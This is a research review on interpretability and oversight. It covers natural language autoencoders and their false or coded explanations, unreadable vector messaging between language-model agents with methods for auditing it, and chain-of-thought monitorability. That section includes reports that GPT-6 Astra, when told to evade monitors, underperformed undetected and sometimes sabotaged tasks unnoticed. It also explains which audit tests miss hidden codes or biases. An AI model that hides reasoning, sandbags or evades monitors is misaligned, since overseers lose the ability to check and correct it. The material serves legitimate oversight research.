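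It is unclear whether further training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to reduce false claims, because true ones help the receiver more, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models. An index combining unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. They point out that training rewards any wording that helps rebuild the vector, whether or not the text supports it.

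### Whether the wording hides a code

The sender and receiver train together, so they could develop a code that an outside reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting explanations before the receiver read them. Paraphrasing, shuffling the paragraphs and translating into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, but shortening also removes some of the text's ordinary meaning. They found little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably develop under enough training pressure.

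Their test can detect a code in the phrasing or order, but not one in the choice of facts. Suppose the sender named a particular king whenever the text was about taxes. A French translation would still name the king, and the receiver would still decode the name as taxes.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the facts themselves. For each specific claim c in an explanation z, Dingeto changed only that claim to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction suffered:

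drop(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

The score r is 0 for a reconstruction no closer to the activation than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Changing a specific claim lowered r by more than 0.05 for 2.1% of the 1,517 claims tested. That percentage is a lower bound, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if it missed specific claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be under 10%.

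Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score depends on the gist. Direct tests of the activations were also about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts than at recovering the gist. Most invented details in this NLA therefore look more like filler than code words.

A private code did appear in a much smaller system. Dingeto built artificial stories and marketplace descriptions from templates, so the true value of every slot was known, and trained NLAs on a small target model that had processed them. In all five standard runs, the sender wrote false values that the receiver relied on. In one case, the code used a slot that the target model had not yet processed.

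Dingeto exposed these codes by replacing the receiver with one trained separately. The share of claims in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% with the original receiver to 8–23% with the independent one, while true claims kept their effect. An auditor can use this swap to distinguish false claims that act as code from true claims that any competent reader would understand.

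*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) explains the weakness by comparing NLAs to signalling games. The receiver is trained to rebuild one activation, but never to rule out a false description. In a test on one released NLA, the correct explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent version of itself with one false claim substituted, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is compatible with guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

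Denamganaï had to assume that the sender's original explanation was true, which is doubtful because most such claims lack support. The result still shows that introducing a falsehood barely changes the reconstruction score. Rewriting the explanations with an uninvolved model had little effect, so Denamganaï also found no sign of a private code, though this test can miss the same things as the other paraphrase tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

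### Carthage and the false start

The warm start trains the sender on Claude's guesses about what a model is thinking, so Zhang and Turner tested what happens when those guesses are bad. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, with explanations limited to 150 tokens. An ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

In one experiment, every summary included the same added sentence, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the sender reliably repeated it. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run, the sentence had disappeared completely. A sentence that never changes has zero entropy, so it conveys nothing about the activation, but it uses up tokens that could help the receiver.

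They then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into each summary in a way that would be hard to remove. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 steps and 0.6% within 200. At the end, only two explanations in 1,000 mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for it.

In the next, more troubling experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. For example, one snippet advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages. A judge model rated the claims at each stage, giving partial credit.

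| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver's FVE on Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims in the finished NLA | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary one, though over 99% of its claims were implausible. Training made it very slightly more truthful and made the ordinary NLA less truthful.

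Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to lie. Earlier work had found that removing an explanation's final paragraph, which describes the last token, makes the reconstruction much worse. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with only that paragraph in its warm-start summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

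The second explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude's false claims depend on the text it is reading, so the receiver could learn which claims go with which texts, much as student models in subliminal learning pick up a preference from numbers. Both explanations could be partly right. Dingeto's results favour the first for an ordinary NLA, but the network that started from falsehoods would need the same claim-by-claim test.

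In a quick follow-up, another NLA started from quotations of the last 64 tokens instead of summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67 by writing passages in roughly the right style, with invented content and often the right last word. Three quite different kinds of text thus led to nearly the same score.

These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own training configuration for it. The exact rates may not apply to larger models, since the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims with an FVE of only 0.61. That comparison is another sign that a higher FVE doesn't mean a more truthful explanation.

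The length limit helped to remove the Carthage sentence because that sentence was useless to the receiver. Even a tight limit does not help to remove a false claim that varies with the activation, since the receiver can learn what the claim indicates.

### Later versions

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the receiver also gets a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. They illustrate the reason for this change with an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is 1 bit of information. But the average of left and right is still zero, so without the noisy copy, the receiver's best single guess does not improve and the sender gets no reward for the word. If the receiver has a noisy copy that lies between right and up, "horizontal" resolves the ambiguity and the sender gets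 a reward.

The explanations predicted about as much as before and contained fewer unsupported claims:

| Target model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward doesn't require it.

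In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a modified model's activations and the original's. Each modified model concealed a secret word, and the explanations revealed the word for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results, including on models left out of that training. A secret word is a useful test because the researchers know the right answer, which they don't when an explanation describes a suspicion or a plan.

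Dingeto changes the target model instead. During its training, linear readers predict chosen facts from its activations, which encourages the model to keep those facts easy to read. An auditor can then train a separate reader and compare its output with the sender's claims. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, such a reader ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without this training.

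The check also worked when an adversary edited explanations to make them false while keeping a good reconstruction score. The AUC was 0.95 with the special training and 0.51, roughly chance, without it. But the sender still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. The designer also has to choose the facts in advance, as in a concept bottleneck model, so the check can't confirm the kind of unexpected claim that led Anthropic to the faulty training data.

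## Vector messages between language-model agents

Natural language autoencoders turn vectors into text that people can read. Some developers of multi-agent systems are instead replacing the text that agents send each other with vectors. This lets the channel carry far more information but leaves an auditor without a transcript.

### How agents exchange vectors

In most systems built from several language models, the agents communicate in text. For example, a planning agent might write a plan, which a second agent reads along with the task. Each token of the plan records a single choice, so the message omits whatever else the planner computed in making it. The second agent then has to process the text from the beginning. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) discusses systems that avoid this by passing internal vectors instead.

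One of these systems, CIPHER, passes a weighted average of the vectors that represent words. If the sender gives "seven" a probability of 60% and "nine" 40%, a text message contains only the word the sender picks, while the average reflects both. Other systems pass hidden states, which are the activation vectors that a layer outputs, or key-value caches. A key-value cache stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The key helps determine how much an attention head copies from the value. If both agents run on the same model, a program can place the sender's cache in front of the receiver's. The receiver then draws on the sender's tokens as if it had processed them itself.

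In the LatentMAS system, the sender runs extra steps, often 40 or more, before passing on its cache. At each step, it uses its own last-layer vector as the next input instead of choosing a token, so these steps produce no text.

Developers hope to gain both accuracy and speed from vector messages. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on converters trained to translate one model's cache into another's and tested on six pairings of models from the open Qwen3 family. When both agents had the question, passing caches gave higher accuracy than passing text on all three benchmarks used in training, with less estimated computation. But *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) points out that the two agents need compatible models or a trained converter, and that people can't read the exchange directly.

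### Nominal size and information used

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, as much as nearly 4,000 tokens. A key-value cache can hold even more. Qwen3-4B's cache stores 288 key-value pairs for every token, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. That makes 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each.

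These figures measure the storage format rather than the content. If the sender has no source of randomness, its cache is a function of the text it has read and can't carry more information about that text than the text contains. For a 100-token prompt, the limit is 1,660 bits, although the cache takes up 118 million bits. The sender's processing can still add usable information, because the receiver may be able to extract an answer from the cache that it couldn't work out from the question.

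How much of a cache the receiver uses depends on what else it has. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver. They ranked the 288 groups by how much accuracy seemed to depend on them, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. When the receiver also had the question, ten groups were nearly as good as all of them:

| Groups kept | GSM8K (school maths) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH-algebra |
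|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.3% | 87.3% | 69.9% |
| 288 | 91.7% | 88.0% | 69.8% |

When the receiver had only the cache, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups and recovered only when the researchers kept more. When the receiver also had the question, it scored 60.5% on GSM8K with 50 randomly chosen groups and 87.6% with the 50 highest-ranked, so part of a cache can apparently disrupt a receiver that would do better with less of it.

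Zhang and Emu cite a related result from Li, An and Du (2026), in which passing a compressed cache matched or beat passing the full one on several benchmarks. Both results show that the receiver could do the tested tasks without the discarded part, but not that this part contained no information. The receiver might have used it for other tasks.

### Replacing the message

Higher accuracy after communication doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender worked out. The extra vectors might help or hurt whatever their content. Zhang and Emu therefore extended the swapping test to vector messages, changing the message just before it entered the receiver and keeping everything else the same. They compared four settings:

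- **True message:** the sender's message about the question being tested.
- **Other-example message:** the same sender's message about a different question from the same benchmark, of similar length.
- **Self-generated message:** one that the receiver produces for itself about the right question, with the same amount of computation.
- **No message.**

From these they define five measures. The first two adapt positive signalling and positive listening from the work on emergent codes:

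| Measure | Calculation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | I(message; X) | Whether the message reveals a chosen fact X about the sender |
| Positive listening | Divergence between predictions with the true message and with none | Whether having a message changes the receiver's predictions |
| Causal influence of communication | Divergence between predictions with the true and other-example messages | Whether it matters which message arrives |
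| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the true message minus accuracy with the other-example message | Whether content about this question helps |
| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the true message minus accuracy with the self-generated message | Whether a separate sender helps |

For X, Zhang and Emu chose whether the sender's own answer was correct. The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average A:

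JS(P,Q) = ½·KL[P || A] + ½·KL[Q || A]

It is 0 bits if the receiver makes identical predictions in both settings and 1 bit if the predictions don't overlap at all.

The accuracy measures split the total effect of the channel into two parts:

true − none = (other-example − none) + (true − other-example)

The left-hand part on the right of the equals sign is the effect of getting some message of the usual kind, and the remainder is the content-attributable gain. Zhang and Emu applied this to LatentMAS with two sizes of Qwen3. The figures are percentage points of accuracy:

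| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Other-example message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

For the smaller model on GSM8K, receiving a message lowered accuracy by about 6 points, but the content about the right question made up for most of the loss. The total effect was therefore close to zero, even though the 95% confidence intervals for both parts exclude zero.

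On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the total gain was 15 points, but more than half of it remained when the message was about a different problem. The total gain is therefore weaker evidence of communication than its size suggests. The audit doesn't explain why an irrelevant message would help. It may lead the receiver to finish sooner, which would help because the experiment cut answers off at 2,048 tokens and scored any without a valid result as wrong.

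On GSM8K with the smaller model, the true message did 2 points worse than the receiver's self-generated message, a difference compatible with zero, so the useful content didn't seem to require a separate sender. On MATH-500 with the larger model, the true message beat the self-generated one by 10 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 20, but beat the irrelevant message by less than 2. By subtraction, the receiver's own message about the right problem was no better than no message. This is weak evidence, because the MATH-500 test had only 40 problems and one run, and 10 points is a net difference of four problems.

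The two divergence measures predicted accuracy poorly. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, some messages greatly changed the receiver's first-token prediction without improving its answers. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where that prediction barely changed. An auditor who treated a small change in the first-token prediction as evidence that a message was harmless could therefore be wrong.

### When the receiver needs the message

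In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a larger audit of the same system. They replaced the cache with one from another example, with zeros, or with random numbers of the same average and spread. They also varied whether the receiver could do the task alone, which Zhang and Emu had not done.

For the tasks where it couldn't, they generated random facts such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". Each example had four of these pairings. The receiver never saw them and had to pick the name that went with a given word. With the true cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache made from pairings that couldn't answer the question, it was right 23–25% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

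With a cache from another example, accuracy fell to about 11%, well below guessing. About 64% of the receiver's answers matched the other example's answer, so it was evidently using the wrong cache. The swap is therefore a good test of whether the receiver uses the cache, but it exaggerates how much the correct message helps, so the cache with irrelevant pairings is the fairer baseline. The result was nearly the same with the facts written as short paragraphs of prose.

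By contrast, giving the receiver another example's cache made little difference on ordinary benchmarks, which it could solve alone. Across seven combinations of benchmark and Qwen3 model, with 500 questions and five runs each, the swap changed average accuracy by at most 1.52 points. Cheng and colleagues showed statistically that the effect was within 2.8 points in all seven, a margin they chose because it was the average gain over text that LatentMAS's developers had reported. The receiver was still processing the cache, since replacing it with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a cache of zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while another example's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

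Both audits tested Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and found that the right content helped, by 5.17 points in one audit and 1.52 in the other. The audits used different questions, but the 1.52-point estimate is probably the better guide to the size of the effect because it is based on far more of them. Cheng and colleagues did not test MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu found the largest gains.

They also ran the test with random facts on two other systems. KVComm passes the caches of selected layers, 11 of 36 in this case. Cache-to-Cache uses a trained converter between different models. These are the average accuracies with Qwen3-8B as receiver:

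| System | True cache | Another example's cache | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100.0% | 11.1% | 24.3% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

KVComm passed nearly a third of the layers but achieved only about a tenth of the effect. Cache-to-Cache conveyed no detectable private facts in its released form, although its messages were nominally enormous. Its developers designed it for models that both read the input, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that its reported gains are false. The perfect score for LatentMAS shows only that the receiver got 2 bits per question, enough to choose among four names.

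### What replacement tests leave open

A replacement test can show that a message's content matters, but not what it means. If the true message raises accuracy by 5 points, the sender may have passed the answer, an intermediate result or a warning about a common mistake. The test with random facts is easier to interpret because the researchers wrote the facts, but it doesn't rule out other content in the cache.

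Zhang and Emu describe a method that can locate which part of a message affects the receiver's answer. An auditor starts with a message from another example, restores one part of the true message, such as the keys in certain layers, and measures how far the receiver's answer moves back toward the one it gives with the full true message. The auditor still has to interpret the vectors in that part.

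A small effect on benchmarks doesn't mean the channel is safe, either. On GSM8K, swapping caches made little difference with Qwen3-8B, yet the same system conveyed random facts to the same model perfectly. An auditor who ran only the benchmark might have concluded that the receiver couldn't read the cache.

Swapping messages between examples also fails to detect content that is the same in every message. If the sender's cache always biased the receiver towards one supplier, a cache from another example would do the same, and the swap would show no difference. To find such a bias, the auditor would need to use messages from a different sender and measure the receiver's choice of supplier as well as its accuracy. Requiring the agents to write a text summary alongside the cache would not solve the problem, because the cache could still carry information that the summary omits.

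### Written reasoning as a channel

A single model can also send messages to itself. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token goes back into the first layer as input, so the text is a channel from one step of the computation to later ones.

Later tokens draw on the cached keys and values of earlier tokens as well as on the text itself. But in an ordinary transformer, information in the cache can only move to higher layers, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the model has layers must at some point pass through a written token. For these long calculations, the text is a bottleneck of at most 16.6 bits per token.

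A model's reasoning text is legible because models learn to write from human language, not because the channel is narrow. It can also be informative because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, training often rewards the final answer without directly scoring the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A second model can read the text and flag suspicious steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, but possibly fragile. Text that looks like ordinary reasoning could also carry a meaning that only the model can decode.

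### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had changed the architecture of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who described a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer.

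Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, explains that a looped transformer passes a token's vector through the same block of layers several times before producing output. Each extra pass takes a whole vector back to an earlier layer, whereas an ordinary model can send back only a token. Looping therefore lets a model calculate for longer between written steps. It also reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance.

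OpenAI has confirmed less about the architecture than some of the coverage suggests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Hashim notes that he did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming recurrence, and that Pachocki promised more details. A later article, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, treats the use of recurrence as established. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates three or four loops, but this is a guess based on Pachocki's remark about depth.

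OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on 3 September, reports that Astra was less monitorable in OpenAI's own tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

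OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. One would expect this if long calculations still have to pass through text.

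The safety overview doesn't mention the architecture, so it doesn't establish that looping caused the decline. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself, and that a larger model would also need to write less. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model. If the next best model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. But the test didn't compare versions of Astra with and without loops.

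Later evidence suggests that architecture is one of several causes. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes and better text prediction in initial training improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The same month, thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI as saying that Astra's successor was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

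Outsiders can't yet check how much of a company's reasoning traffic bypasses text. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish independently verified figures for opaque serial depth, a measure of how long a calculation can run without producing readable text. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is a rough, unverified statement of this kind. Redwood also asks companies to disclose whether agents receive parts of each other's key-value caches, because a shared cache could allow much unreadable communication while barely increasing the depth.
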